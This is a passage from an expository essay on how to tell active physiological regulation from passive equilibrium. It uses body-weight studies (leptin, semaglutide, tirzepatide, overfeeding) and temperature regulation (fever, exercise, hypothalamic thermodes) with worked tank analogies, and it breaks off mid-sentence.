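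This is good evidence that the lesion moved a defended level. It doesn't show that the lateral hypothalamus stores a target weight, because a weaker drive to eat would also lower the level $s/h$ in Wirtshafter and Davis's model.

### Supplying the missing hormone

Researchers can test the sensor in people without damaging anything. Fat cells release less leptin after weight loss, so an experimenter can inject enough to make up the difference. The person is still thin, but the leptin level no longer reflects the weight loss. In the tank example, the equivalent test was to change the float's reading without changing the water level.

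In *Low-dose leptin reverses skeletal muscle, autonomic, and neuroendocrine adaptations to maintenance of reduced weight* (2005), Rosenbaum, Goldsmith and colleagues gave small doses of leptin to people who were keeping their weight below its usual level. The treatment reversed changes in their muscles, hormones and the part of the nervous system that governs functions such as heart rate. According to the 2025 review on adipocyte mass, replacing leptin also partly restores the lost energy expenditure. If that loss came entirely from having a smaller body, replacing leptin should not reverse any of it, unless leptin raises expenditure at any weight.

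Leptin is an imperfect gauge of fat, however. Müller and colleagues note that when people eat less, leptin falls sooner and further than fat does. Food intake also changes the body's fat signals within hours, which Speakman and colleagues compare to repeatedly splashing a thermostat's sensor with hot and cold water. The body may therefore be responding to a shortage of food as well as a shortage of fat. Giving obese people extra leptin also causes much less weight loss than expected if leptin were the main signal to a set point, perhaps because the body resists weight loss more strongly than weight gain.

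### Regain after people stop an appetite drug

The obesity drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide work mostly by reducing how much people eat. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Malnutrition and Metabolic Failure in High-Potency Incretin Therapy*, published in 2026, covers 19 trials. People on a high oral dose of semaglutide were eating 39 per cent less by week 20, and at a lunch with unlimited food they ate 241 kcal less than people on placebo. Tirzepatide reduced intake by about 350 kcal a day.

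People regain much of the lost weight if they stop taking tirzepatide. In SURMOUNT-4, a randomized trial published in 2024, participants took the drug for 36 weeks and lost 20.9 per cent of their weight on average. Half of them then switched to a placebo without being told. A year later, this group weighed about 10 per cent less than at the start of the trial, having regained roughly half of the lost weight. Those who stayed on the drug lost a little more.

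Weight regain does not prove a set point, because a passive system regains weight too. Speakman and colleagues' imaginary dieter, for example, regained weight after going back to 12 megajoules a day. Many people would still take regain as proof of a set point, and the 2025 review on adipocyte mass describes effective treatments as lowering the set point for as long as they continue.

A rough calculation shows that the average regain does little to distinguish a defended set point from a passive equilibrium. If three-quarters of the regained tissue is fat, each kilogram stores about 7,500 kcal. With the illustrative saving of 25 kcal a day per kilogram lost, someone with no defended set point who returned at once to their old intake would regain about 70 per cent of the loss in a year. Adding an appetite response of 95 kcal a day per kilogram lost would restore nearly all of it within eight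 months. The people in the trial regained weight more slowly than either calculation predicts. Some were probably still trying to eat less, and the drug takes several weeks to clear. The appetite figure also can't hold for such large losses, because someone who had lost 22 kg would have to eat about 2,100 kcal a day more than before treatment.

Regain also can't show whether the drug had lowered a target or had pushed against one that stayed where it was. *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau* models the second possibility, writing the change in intake as

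$$\Delta I = -P - k\,\Delta W = -k\left(\Delta W + \frac{P}{k}\right)$$

where $P$ is the strength of the treatment and $\Delta W$ is the change in weight. (The second form is just a rearrangement of the first.) It describes a controller with no push on it and a target that is $P/k$ kilograms lower. A treatment with $P = 950$ kcal a day and $k = 95$ is equivalent to a target 10 kg below the old one. When treatment stops, $P$ becomes zero, and both descriptions predict the same recovery. The paper also allows a treatment to change $k$, so a drug might weaken the feedback as well as push against it.

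Regain shows that spending months at a lower weight doesn't make that weight permanent. To find out whether the body is actively restoring the old weight, researchers would have to measure that effort after the drug has cleared but before the weight has returned.

| After the drug clears, at the reduced weight | Passive return | Active defence |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Rises | Rises |
| Food intake | Same as before treatment | Higher than before treatment |
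| Energy expenditure | What the smaller body needs | Less than the smaller body needs, or unchanged if appetite does all the work |

Researchers already test these drugs with an unlimited lunch, which could provide the second row. The same caution applies to regain after dieting. Contestants in *The Biggest Loser*, a televised weight-loss competition, lost 58 kg on average and had regained 41 kg six years later. Müller and colleagues note that people took this regain as evidence for a set point.

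### Why the human evidence stays unresolved

Much of the difficulty comes from measuring food intake. Müller and colleagues describe a controlled study in which researchers underfed and overfed healthy volunteers. The researchers calculated each person's energy balance once from intake and expenditure, and once from changes in fat and lean tissue. The two results differed by about 800 to 1,000 kcal a day, several times the size of the responses researchers are looking for. The best available method combines measurements of expenditure and body composition, but it gives only an average intake over at least three or four weeks.

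When a person's weight hardly changes over a year, their energy intake and expenditure must nearly match, whatever keeps the weight steady. Speakman and colleagues calculate, for example, that an average western European man who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27 per cent more energy than he used. A match this close is therefore not independent evidence of regulation.

Keijer and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the two theories in humans, mainly because nobody can change one variable at a time. This is difficult even in mice. In one of their own experiments, they compared mice on 30 per cent smaller portions of high-fat food with mice on unlimited low-fat food. The groups differed in energy intake as well as diet, and the timing of the restricted meals may have made the mice on small portions more active. In hindsight, the researchers would have added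 a group that ate the low-fat food in portions matched for calories.

An experimenter must also work out what the body defends. Body weight is the easiest quantity to measure, but the experiments with four cursors showed that an observer who tests the wrong variable may find only weak signs of control. Fat and lean tissue usually rise and fall together, so the experimenter needs a situation in which they change at different rates, such as recovery from severe underfeeding. Fat returns faster than lean tissue, and people go on overeating until the lean tissue has recovered, by which time they may be fatter than at the start. If the body defended only its fat, the overeating should have stopped earlier. Müller and colleagues take the case for lean tissue seriously, but point out that nobody has found the signal it would have to send to the brain. They also see a logical problem, because the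 regained lean tissue would raise energy needs and so drive still more eating.

Müller and colleagues suggest that the body controls energy expenditure, and that weight follows from a loosely controlled intake. As evidence, they note that total expenditure levels off in people who exercise a great deal, because the body spends less energy at rest. The 1995 experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. A body that held its total expenditure constant would have to burn more energy per kilogram after losing weight, but the volunteers burned less. Müller and colleagues' version can accommodate this result because it allows expenditure to vary between a lower and an upper limit. The dual intervention point model similarly allows weight to vary within a range, with active control only at the two ends.

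## What do the size and direction of a disturbance reveal?

A system that acts only outside a certain range can look controlled or uncontrolled, depending on how hard an experimenter pushes it. We can build one from the tank, whose tap adds 10 litres a day and whose leak drains a tenth of the contents each day. We give the pump a dead band from 90 to 110 litres, in which it stays off. It removes 0.4 litres a day for every litre above 110, adds 0.4 litres a day for every litre below 90, and can't move more than 2 litres a day either way.

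| Hose adds (litres a day) | Level with the pump | Effort | Level without a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 1 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 3 | 114 | −1.6 | 130 |
| 3.5 | 115 | −2 | 135 |
| 5 | 130 | −2 | 150 |

Each extra litre a day from the hose raises the level by 10 litres inside the band, by 2 litres while the pump can still respond, and by 10 litres again once the pump is at its limit. An experimenter who tried only 0.5 litres a day would conclude that nothing regulates the tank. An experimenter who tried only 5 litres a day, and recorded only the level, would see a rise of 30 litres, the same as in a tank with no pump that leaked a sixth of its contents each day.

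An experimenter can avoid this problem by testing a range of disturbance sizes and looking for bends in the curve. In this example, the curve bends at 110 litres, the edge of the dead band, and at 115 litres, where the pump saturates. The experimenter also needs to record the pump's effort, because a curve can bend without any control. A lake with a second, higher outlet, for example, rises more slowly once the water reaches that outlet. With the pump, effort should begin at the first bend and stop growing at the second.

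A brief disturbance can also reveal the band. If a 14-litre bucket raises the level to 114, the pump lowers it to 110 in about two days. The pump then switches off, and the leak takes another 23 days to lower the level to 101. An experimenter who watched for a week would see the level fall quickly and then seem to stall above its starting point.

The starting point also matters. Suppose the hose has been adding 1 litre a day for years, so the tank rests at 110. Adding another litre a day raises the level by only 2 litres, but turning the hose off lowers it by 10. The tank therefore seems to resist only rises, even though the pump works the same way in both directions.

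### Two limits on body fat

The dual intervention point model proposes a similar arrangement for body fat. As Speakman and colleagues describe it, weight drifts with food supply and habits until fat reaches a lower or an upper limit, where active regulation begins. The model has no target, and each limit can move without the other, so the gap may be wide in one person and narrow in another. In a household thermostat, by contrast, the two switching points lie on either side of one target and move together when someone turns the dial.

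The proposed evolutionary reason is that a very thin animal risks starvation and a very fat one is more likely to be caught by predators. Once early humans had fire and weapons and lived in groups, about two million years ago, predators mattered much less, and random mutations could shift the upper limit with little effect on survival. Where food is plentiful, weight then drifts up to each person's upper limit, which would explain why only some people become obese.

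*Obesity*, a review of evolutionary explanations, summarises Speakman's mathematical argument for two limits on body fatness. Natural selection would favour one tightly held level only if fatness had an unrealistically large effect on the risk of death. With more realistic effects, the falling risk of starvation and the rising risk of predation roughly cancel out over a wide range as fatness increases. The review also describes a rival model by Higginson and colleagues in which the limits move together, but attributes this to the model's assumptions. These arguments concern what could have evolved, so they don't show that people have such limits.

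To confirm the limits, researchers would have to find the weights at which compensation begins in individual people. They could hold one person at several weights, from perhaps 15 per cent below usual to 15 per cent above, and measure appetite and energy expenditure at each. The model predicts no compensation at the middle weights and increasing compensation beyond each limit, whereas proportional control around a set point predicts compensation as soon as weight leaves the set point. Group averages won't show the limits if they differ between people, because averaging smooths the curve. The researchers would also need to show that the limits are separate, by finding something that moves one but not the other.

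The 1995 experiment that held people above and below their usual weight tested too few weights to find a bend, but its results are hard to reconcile with the model. An obese person whose weight had drifted up to a high upper limit should be able to lose a lot of weight before reaching the lower limit. Yet after a loss of at least 10 per cent, energy expenditure per kilogram of fat-free mass fell at least as much in the obese volunteers as in those who had never been obese. The model can fit this result only if the obese volunteers also had high lower limits, perhaps because the two limits are linked after all.

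One trial, reported in *Changes in Weight, Waist Circumference and Compensatory Responses*, varied the size of the disturbance by assigning sedentary, overweight postmenopausal women to exercise that used 4, 8 or 12 kcal per kilogram of body weight each week. It compared their weight loss with a prediction. The 4 kcal group lost at least as much as predicted, and the 8 kcal group stayed close to the prediction from week 7 to week 23. The 12 kcal group began to show compensation only in week 10.

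Only the largest disturbance met resistance, which resembles a dead band, but the heavy exercise itself may be a better explanation. It could have caused the compensation by, for instance, making the women hungrier or less active for the rest of the day. If resistance had instead begun after a certain loss of weight, the 8 kcal group should have reached that loss by about week 15 and shown resistance too. A sweep is easier to interpret when the disturbance has no such side effects.

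### One resting state or a line of them

The pump is off inside the dead band, but the level still returns to 100 litres because the leak depends on the level. If someone shuts the tap and plugs the leak, the level can rest anywhere between 90 and 110 litres, and adding 5 litres raises it from 100 to 105, where it stays. "Free movement" between two limits could describe either case, and a brief push inside the band distinguishes the two.

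The same question arises for a person on a fixed diet. Chow and Hall (2008), in *The Dynamics of Human Body Weight Change*, analysed models that track fat mass $F$ and lean mass $L$ when food intake can't respond to weight. In their numerical example, a person's daily energy use in megajoules is

$$E = 0.14L + 0.05F + 1.55$$

with both masses in kilograms. Someone who eats 10 MJ a day is in energy balance with 50 kg of lean tissue and 29 kg of fat, but also with 55 kg of lean tissue and 15 kg of fat. Because there are two unknowns and only one equation, energy balance gives a whole line of possible bodies.

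Whether a person can stay at any point on that line depends on which fuels the body burns. In some models, a body in energy balance also burns exactly as much fat as it takes in, so its composition doesn't change. In others, a body in energy balance can still burn more fat than it takes in while it builds lean tissue. Its composition then keeps changing until fat and lean tissue are each in balance, which happens at only one point. Nearly all the earlier models that Chow and Hall examined had a line of resting states.

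Neither dieting nor aerobic exercise can show whether the body has a single resting state or a line of them. Chow and Hall proved that for every model with a line of resting states, there is a model with a single resting state that responds to a change in food intake in exactly the same way. In both, a dieting body loses fat and lean tissue along a fixed curve and returns along the same curve when the old diet resumes. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to move the body off the curve by changing its composition directly. Chow and Hall simulated removing 10 kg of fat from a person on a reduced diet. In the single-state model, the body ended up as it would have without the removal, while in the other model it settled at a different weight and composition.

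Removing 10 kg of fat would make a lasting difference of less than 10 kg. According to the equations, a person who has settled on 10 MJ a day has about 47 kg of lean tissue and 37 kg of fat. Removing the fat cuts energy use by 0.5 MJ a day, so the person starts storing energy. In the model with a line of resting states, the person ends with about 49 kg of lean tissue and 32 kg of fat, 3 kg lighter than before. In the single-state model, all the fat comes back. Reaching the final state would take years of eating the same amount.

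Chow and Hall found one relevant clinical study. Forty men with growth hormone deficiency took the hormone for 18 months, which changed their body composition considerably. Eighteen months after stopping, they were very close to their original composition, with 2 per cent more lean mass. This favours a single resting state, but nobody had repeated the study, and the 2 per cent difference could mean either that the men were still slowly returning to their original composition or that it had shifted.

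Liposuction comes closer to the simulated test. According to *Energy homeostasis in leptin deficient Lepob/ob mice*, people who were not obese regained their previous overall level of fat within a year of the operation. *Efficacy of Liposuction in the Treatment of Lipedema* reports that fat removed from the thighs and buttocks came back on the abdomen instead. But these patients could eat as they liked, so their appetite may have restored the fat, and we can't use the result to decide which of Chow and Hall's models is right.

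A body could also have several separate resting states. It would then recover from a small push, while a large one would move it permanently into another state. *Quantitative approaches to energy and glucose homeostasis* points out that a large enough push might therefore move someone from a dangerous state to a healthier one. Chow and Hall think several resting states are less likely because they would need finely tuned conditions, but the possibility means that recovery from one push doesn't prove there is only one resting state. None of these possibilities requires active control, since a completely passive body with fixed food intake could have one resting state, several or a line of them.

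### Does the body resist gain as strongly as loss?

As people lose weight, their appetite increases and their energy expenditure falls, and both changes oppose further loss (*The Role of Leptin in the Development of Energy Homeostatic Systems*). In the classic Minnesota experiment, published in 1950, volunteers of normal weight lost a quarter of their body weight on a very low-calorie diet. *Physical activity and body-weight regulation* (Westerterp, 2019) reports that 58 per cent of the fall in their energy expenditure came from physical activity, mainly because they moved less. When the restriction ended, the volunteers regained weight so quickly that they must have been overeating. In most overfeeding studies, by contrast, the energy people used for activity rose no more than was needed to move a heavier body.

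Everyday experience also suggests that gaining weight is easier than losing it, though the pushes toward gain and loss are rarely equal and opposite. A dieter eats less in spite of hunger, while tasty food increases the desire to eat. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* distinguishes interventions by how fat and food intake change. They move in opposite directions if the intervention changes the energy flows, as exercise does, and in the same direction if it changes appetite. Weight gain on tasty food therefore can't be fairly compared with weight loss through exercise.

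Controlled overfeeding is a better disturbance to study. In *The response to long-term overfeeding in identical twins* (1990), 12 pairs of young men ate 1,000 kcal a day more than usual on 84 of 100 days. They gained 8.1 kg on average, but individual gains ranged from 4.3 to 13.3 kg.

The average weight gain leaves little room for active resistance. At 7,500 kcal per kilogram, 8.1 kg stores about 61,000 of the 84,000 extra kcal. The rest comes to about 230 kcal a day, and the cost of digesting the extra food and maintaining a heavier body could account for most of it. The man who gained least is harder to explain, because even if he gained nothing but fat, he stored only about 40,000 kcal, less than half of the surplus. Müller and colleagues report that weight gain varied much more between pairs than within them, which suggests that genes influence the response but doesn't show how.

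*The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* (Lund et al., 2020) reports that four months after the twins returned to normal life, they had lost 7 of the 8 kg they had gained. With the illustrative saving of 25 kcal a day per kilogram used earlier, a passive body would have lost less than 3 kg in that time. Losing 7 kg requires a total response of about 130 kcal a day per kilogram, close to the 120 used earlier for people losing weight on canagliflozin. On these rough figures, the twins' bodies opposed the gain about as strongly as the patients' bodies opposed the loss. The calculation may exaggerate the response, since some of the early loss was probably water and some of the men may have lost weight on purpose.

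The results were different in *Long-term increase of fat mass after a four week intervention*, in which volunteers ate about 70 per cent more than usual, mostly fast food, and limited their exercise. They gained 6.4 kg. A year later they were still 1.5 kg above their starting weight on average, and only a third had come back to within half a kilogram of it at 6 or 12 months. A passive body would have lost about 70 per cent of the gain in a year, and they lost 77 per cent, so active defence isn't needed to explain the recovery.

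Short experiments show even less compensation. In *Measurement of Ad Libitum Food Intake, Physical Activity, and Sedentary Time*, volunteers did not eat less after three days of overfeeding, although they had burned an extra 233 kcal a day during those three days. *Genotype dependency of the thermic effect of a meal* (1986) reports that six pairs of twins had a 7 per cent higher resting metabolic rate after eating 1,000 extra kcal a day for 22 days, but the increase was not statistically significant. However, Lund and colleagues cite a 21-day overfeeding study in which people ate much less afterwards. Three days at 1,000 extra kcal a day would add less than half a kilogram, which may be too little to move body weight outside a dead band, the range within which the body does not correct changes.

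Animal experiments give the strongest evidence of a defence against weight gain. In *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*, Lund, Ranea-Robles and colleagues (2024) fed male mice through a stomach tube at 50 per cent above their energy needs for 14 days. The mice's weight rose by 28 per cent, and from day 5 they ate nothing voluntarily.

That pause in eating isn't strong evidence by itself, because an animal with a full stomach has no reason to eat. The mice's behavior after the tube feeding stopped is more informative. They kept eating less than usual for several days and returned to their starting weight within a week. Obese mice did much the same and returned to their obese weight.

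A wide dead band above the starting weight doesn't fit this recovery well. If there were one, the mice should have started eating normally as soon as they reached its upper edge, then lost the remaining weight slowly. Instead, their appetite returned gradually and reached normal at about the same time as their weight.

The mice also illustrate saturation. Once their voluntary intake reached zero, they couldn't reduce it any further, and their weight kept rising. The 2020 review by Lund and colleagues describes two rhesus monkeys that ate nothing for up to 35 days after prolonged overfeeding.

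### Low leptin and high leptin

One explanation for a weaker defence against gain is that the brain responds to leptin mainly when there is too little of it. In *Effects of chronic leptin infusion on subsequent body weight and composition*, Ravussin, LeDuc and colleagues (2014) describe a leptin threshold set by genes and early development. Hunger rises and energy expenditure falls when leptin drops below this threshold, but increases above it have little effect.

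Leptin treatment in people supports this idea. Replacing leptin after weight loss reversed two-thirds of the fall in total energy expenditure, according to the 2016 review by Müller and colleagues, but extra leptin does little at a person's usual weight or above. *Understanding Human Physiological Limitations and Societal Pressures in Favor of Overeating* likewise concludes that leptin controls hunger during an energy shortage and doesn't suppress weight gain.

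Ravussin and colleagues raised the leptin dose in lean mice in steps from 1 to 25 micrograms a day over 18 weeks. The mice lost 30 per cent of their fat at the lowest dose, then stayed about level, with 2.2 grams of fat at the first dose and 2.4 grams at the last. Untreated mice fattened from 2.9 to 4.6 grams over the same period, so leptin may have been preventing a gain throughout, even though the response looks flat above the lowest dose. The dose rose as the mice aged, so the experiment can't show whether 1 microgram a day would have prevented the gain just as well.

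Other animal experiments suggest that high leptin does have an effect. *Caloric Restriction and Hypothalamic Leptin Gene Therapy Have Differential Effects* reports that raising leptin in rats' hypothalamus with gene therapy prevented weight gain without reducing appetite. To hold other rats at the same weight, the researchers had to cut their food by 15 per cent. According to the 2020 review by Lund and colleagues, normal rodents eat little for several days after forced overfeeding, but rats with defective leptin receptors resume overeating within a day.

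Leptin can't be the whole defence against weight gain, though. In the 2024 mouse experiment, leptin had returned to normal three or four days after the overfeeding, but the mice were still eating less than usual. Some other signal, or a lasting effect of the earlier high leptin, must have kept their appetite down. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* says that nobody knows how the body keeps weight below an upper limit.

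### Four causes of a lopsided response

An unequal response to equal and opposite pushes can have several causes. Imagine four tanks that all rest at 100 litres. In each, removing 3 litres a day lowers the level to 94, and adding 3 raises it to 120.

- The first has a *one-sided target*. Its pump adds water below 100 and never responds above it. (To reach the same levels as the others, this tank has a tap of 15 litres a day, a leak of 0.15 and a gain of 0.35.)
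- The second has *unequal effectors*, the parts that produce the output. Its pump responds to every deviation, but with a gain of 0.4 when it adds water and only 0.05 when it removes it.
- The third has *unequal passive flows*. Its pump has a gain of 0.05 both ways, but the leak changes by 0.45 litres a day per litre below 100 and by 0.1 above.
- The fourth has *unequal saturation*. Its gain is 0.4 both ways, but it can't remove more than 1 litre a day.

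| Tank | Effort when the level is 94 | Effort when the level is 120 | Level if the hose adds only 1 litre a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided target | +2.1 | 0 | 106.7 |
| Unequal effectors | +2.4 | −1 | 106.7 |
| Unequal passive flows | +0.3 | −1 | 106.7 |
| Unequal saturation | +2.4 | −1 | 102 |

The experimenter can identify unequal saturation with small pushes, because that tank responds equally in both directions until the pump reaches its limit. To test for unequal passive flows, the experimenter can switch off the pump and repeat both pushes. If the response is still lopsided, the flows are the cause. To test for unequal effectors, the experimenter measures effort per litre of deviation on each side of the set point. In the second tank, this is 0.4 below the set point and 0.05 above it.

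A system with a one-sided target makes no effort to lower the level, however far above 100 it is pushed. A broken outlet pump would produce the same result, so the experimenter must drive the pump directly to check that it works. If the pump works but doesn't start when the float reads too high, the target or the sensing is one-sided.

For body weight, different parts of the response may have different causes. Underfed people moved less, but overfed people didn't move more, which looks like the result of unequal effectors or perhaps a one-sided target for activity alone. Appetite in mice is clearly not one-sided. A weak response to extra leptin could come from a threshold or a form of saturation.

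Ravussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice that can't make leptin received a steady dose matching the level in lean mice and grew obese on a high-fat diet. These mice still responded to extra leptin, whereas normal mice that grew equally fat on the same diet had become resistant. So long exposure to high leptin causes at least part of the weak response to it. An experimenter who raises leptin only in obese animals could see this loss of sensitivity and wrongly conclude that the system never opposed weight gain.

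## How can a target that has moved be told from a system that has none?

Sometimes a quantity settles at a new level because its set point has moved. But if we accept this explanation for every change, no observation can count against a set point.

*Neurones and Temperature Regulation* (Hammel, 1965) used a moving set point to explain dogs' responses across a wide range of conditions. Hammel measured the temperature of the hypothalamus in dogs that were resting, sleeping, exercising or feverish, in hot, neutral and cold surroundings. Their responses fitted a proportional controller, provided its set point rose in the cold and in fever, and fell in the heat and at the onset of sleep and exercise. Hammel wrote only that the dogs responded "as if" the set point had moved.

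Such a fit is easy to get. Suppose that a dog loses heat by panting at a rate

$$R = R_0 + \alpha(T - r)$$

where $R_0$ is the resting rate, $\alpha$ the gain, $T$ the temperature of the hypothalamus and $r$ the set point. Let the gain be 20 watts per degree. If a dog at 39 °C loses 10 watts more than at rest, its set point must be 38.5 °C. If the same dog at 39 °C later loses 30 watts more than at rest, its set point must have fallen to 37.5 °C. Some value of $r$ fits any panting rate, so a set point calculated in this way is only another way of writing down how hard the dog is panting.

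To be more than that, the set point has to predict something that the experimenter didn't use to calculate it:

- *Other responses at the same moment.* A dog at 39 °C with a set point of 40 °C should shiver, restrict the blood flow to its skin and look for somewhere warm.
- *The response to a new push.* If someone cools the dog after it has settled at the new level, it should work to return to that level, not to the old one.
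- *The order of events.* If the target moves first, the dog's effort should change before its temperature does.

A set point that fails these predictions is wrong, at least for the case in question.

### The same temperature in fever and in exercise

A person developing a fever and a person running may both have a temperature of 38 °C and rising. If their temperatures are rising equally fast, their bodies are storing heat at the same rate. Warming a 70 kg body by 2 °C in an hour takes a heat surplus of about 135 watts. The figures below are illustrative, but they show how the two cases differ.

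| | Heat produced (watts) | Heat lost (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Resting at a normal temperature | 100 | 100 |
| Rising fever | 200 | 65 |
| Running | 900 | 765 |

The feverish person shivers and loses less heat than a healthy person at rest, even though a warmer body would passively lose more. The runner sweats and loses nearly eight times as much heat as at rest. So at the same temperature, the feverish body is working to get warmer and the runner's body is working to get cooler. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, a raised set point explains the fever, including why a feverish mammal may seek warmth when it is already too warm. The runner's heat is a disturbance that the body is opposing.

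Heat production alone would be misleading, because it is high in both the runner and the person who is shivering. The runner's muscles produce heat as a by-product of running, while shivering produces little besides heat. Heat loss is a better guide, and so is behaviour, such as whether the person reaches for a blanket or a fan.

The contrast disappears later in the illness. Once the fever has levelled off, the patient no longer needs to shiver. When it breaks, the patient sweats and throws off the blankets at 39 °C, just as an overheated runner would. An observer who arrived then would need to know that the patient had not been exercising to tell the two apart. During the plateau, a small change in temperature would distinguish them. If sponging with cool water lowers the patient's temperature from 39 to 38.5 °C, the patient should start to shiver, whereas a runner who has stopped to rest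 at 38.5 °C should still be sweating.

Physiologists long disagreed about whether exercise raises the set point for body temperature, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. *Rheostasis* (Mrosovsky, 1990), a book about changes in the levels that animals defend, describes Nielsen's 1938 finding that body temperature during exercise rises to a steady level. This level depends on how hard the person is working but, over a wide range, not on the temperature of the surroundings, which looked like regulation around a higher set point. Hammel's dogs, however, responded as if exercise lowered the set point. By 1990, Mrosovsky judged that most of the evidence favoured an unchanged set point, with heat from the muscles pushing temperature above it.

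Runners sweat well before their temperature levels off, which counts against a raised set point. If the target had risen to 39 °C, a runner at 38 °C should conserve heat until reaching it. An unchanged set point with proportional control also explains why harder work leads to a higher temperature, since the body needs a larger deviation from the set point to drive more heat loss.

Some of the rise in body temperature during exercise may still be a real fever. Mrosovsky cites a study by Cannon and Kluger in which an hour on an exercise bicycle made people's bodies release something that caused fever when injected into rats. A disturbance and a moved target can therefore occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

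### A moved target or an unmeasured input

Hammel's dogs may have seemed to shift their set points because their bodies sensed temperature outside the hypothalamus as well as in it. Muscles contain temperature sensors, and Mitchell and colleagues presume that these contribute during exercise. If warm muscles add to the signal for panting, a dog will pant more than its brain temperature accounts for, and someone who measures only brain temperature will think the set point has dropped.

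Skin temperature can produce the same effect. Physiologists often approximate the signal that drives sweating as a weighted average,

$$S = wT_{\text{core}} + (1 - w)T_{\text{skin}}$$

Suppose that the core has a weight of 0.9 and that sweating begins whenever $S$ reaches 36.6 °C.

| Skin temperature | Core temperature at which sweating begins |
|---|---|
| 30 °C | 37.3 °C |
| 33 °C | 37.0 °C |
| 36 °C | 36.7 °C |

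Anyone who measured only core temperature would find a set point that rises in the cold and falls in the heat, as Hammel reported. When skin temperature is included, the threshold stays at 36.6 °C. Hammel later described skin temperature as adjusting the set point for the core, while Mitchell and colleagues count it as part of the regulated quantity. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions about sweating. An experimenter should therefore check for a fixed threshold in a different variable before concluding that a target has moved. The tracking task with four cursors raised a similar problem, since the subject could be controlling the gap between two cursors rather than the position of either one.

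### Targets that follow the clock or the season

In 1929, the physiologist Walter Cannon gave the normal daily range of human body temperature as 36.3 to 37.3 °C. Textbooks usually attribute this daily rhythm to a set point that rises and falls. This explanation is attractive because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, mammals can prevent changes of this size. But people also produce heat by moving and eating during the day, and proportional control would let some of that heat raise their temperature.

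A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping volunteers in bed in a room at constant temperature and giving them small, evenly spaced meals. The researcher would then warm them at different hours and record the core and skin temperatures at which they begin to sweat. If the threshold rises and falls with the rhythm, the target is moving. If it stays the same, the rhythm comes from changes in heat production or loss.

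Birds provide some of the clearest evidence for moving targets. Junglefowl, the wild relatives of domestic chickens, lose 10 to 15 per cent of their weight while sitting on their eggs. According to Mrosovsky, a sitting hen eats little even when food is within reach of the nest, whereas a chicken that isn't incubating will work for food after losing 10 per cent of its weight. This suggests that the hen's target weight falls during incubation, although biologists used to put the loss down to the strain of nesting.

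Researchers took away sitting hens' food for six days and then returned it. The hens ate more than usual and regained weight, but only to the weight expected of unfasted hens at that stage of incubation. The results were similar early and late in incubation, so the weight the hens defended must have been falling. The extra eating is essential evidence of a defended weight, because the weight of a hen without one would also drift back towards that of the others.

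Svalbard ptarmigan, a kind of Arctic grouse, are often 30 per cent fat in autumn and lose this fat over the winter, even in cages with unlimited food. When experimenters withheld food for about a week in December, the birds ate more afterwards and returned to the normal weight for the time of year. Similarly, white-crowned sparrows that miss meals while fattening for migration then gain weight faster than usual until they have caught up, which shows that they don't normally fatten as fast as they can.

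An animal can return to a high weight after a fast even if its target hasn't risen. Rats that have grown fat on tasty supermarket food regain their high weight after a fast, but more slowly than rats fed ordinary chow regain theirs, and they put up with less bitterness or work to get food. Hungry rats normally run more in an exercise wheel, but the fat rats don't until their weight has dropped to about that of chow-fed rats. Mrosovsky concludes that in most such cases the food pushes weight above a target that hasn't moved.

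Quinine, a bitter drug, gives the opposite result. Rats that eat food containing quinine lose weight and settle at a lower level, and rats made thin before they get the drug gain weight until they reach the same level. Bitterness can't be the whole reason, because quinine also lowers weight when an implanted pump delivers it. So quinine seems to move the defended weight, while the other diet seems only to push against it, even though the two diets have similar effects on weight.

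In a small experiment by Cabanac and Rabe, volunteers who had lost 3.1 kg on a monotonous liquid diet were not troubled by hunger, and sugar in the stomach still made sweet tastes less pleasant to them, as it had before the diet. In an earlier study, people who ate less and lost a similar amount, 2.7 kg, dreamt of food and found sweet tastes pleasant or neutral even after a load of sugar. The difference suggests that the monotonous diet had lowered the defended weight, but Mrosovsky thinks the result needs confirmation.

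### Heating and cooling the hypothalamus

Experimenters can also give the body a false temperature reading with a *thermode*, a thin device implanted in the brain that heats or cools the tissue around it. If the body uses the hypothalamus as a thermometer, cooling a small part of it should make the animal shiver and warm itself even though its body temperature is normal. If the hypothalamus contains no temperature sensor, the cooling should have almost no effect on the rest of the body.

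Hammel and four colleagues argued in 1963 that the hypothalamus acts as a proportional controller with an adjustable set point. According to Macmillan Learning's textbook page *Figure 29.13 The Hypothalamus Regulates Body Temperature*, Heller's 1974 experiments on hibernating species agreed with the earlier work on dogs. Mitchell and colleagues report that in mammals generally, a change of about 1 °C in hypothalamic temperature can trigger the full range of automatic responses to heat or cold.

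The false reading affects behaviour as well as reflexes. In *Behavioral Thermoregulation in Response to Heating and Cooling of the Hypothalamic Preoptic*, Robinson and Hammel (1968) cooled part of the hypothalamus and nearby tissue to 32 °C in dogs that could press a bar for heat, and the dogs became much more motivated to press it. The room was at −5 °C, so the false reading probably strengthened a response to real cold. The same result in a warm room would be more striking.

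The experimenter also has to be sure which tissue the thermode is affecting. Some thermodes have no insulation along the shaft, so they heat or cool the tissue above the target too, according to a review by Spector.

How far a false reading from one sensor shifts body temperature depends on the body's other sensors. Researchers have controlled the temperatures of goats' skin, trunk and brain separately, using water sprays and baths on the skin, and heat exchangers in the blood vessels. The trunk and brain contributed about equally to the signal that controls body temperature. Suppose a goat is normally at 39 °C throughout and an experimenter holds its brain at 38 °C. The average of brain and trunk returns to 39 °C only if the trunk warms to 40 °C. Under proportional control the trunk would not get that warm, but the false reading would still make it overheat.

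In other animals, the same test could easily miss the control system. Warming the hypothalamus of one desert lizard didn't make it pant unless the rest of its core was above 38 °C. Some birds rely entirely on sensors outside the hypothalamus to monitor their core temperature. The sensor also isn't necessarily where the temperature is most stable. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an insulated flask in a water bath with a thermostat. The temperature in the flask varies less than the temperature in the bath, but the thermostat senses only the bath.

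Mammals can respond when an experimenter changes the temperature of the hypothalamus by a few tenths of a degree. Nobody has explained why, in pigs that were free to move, this temperature often varied by 1 °C with no apparent response.

Even a clear response to a false reading doesn't reveal a stored target, because misleading the sensor has the same effect as moving the target. If the sensor reads the true value $x$ with an error $e$, a proportional controller's effort is

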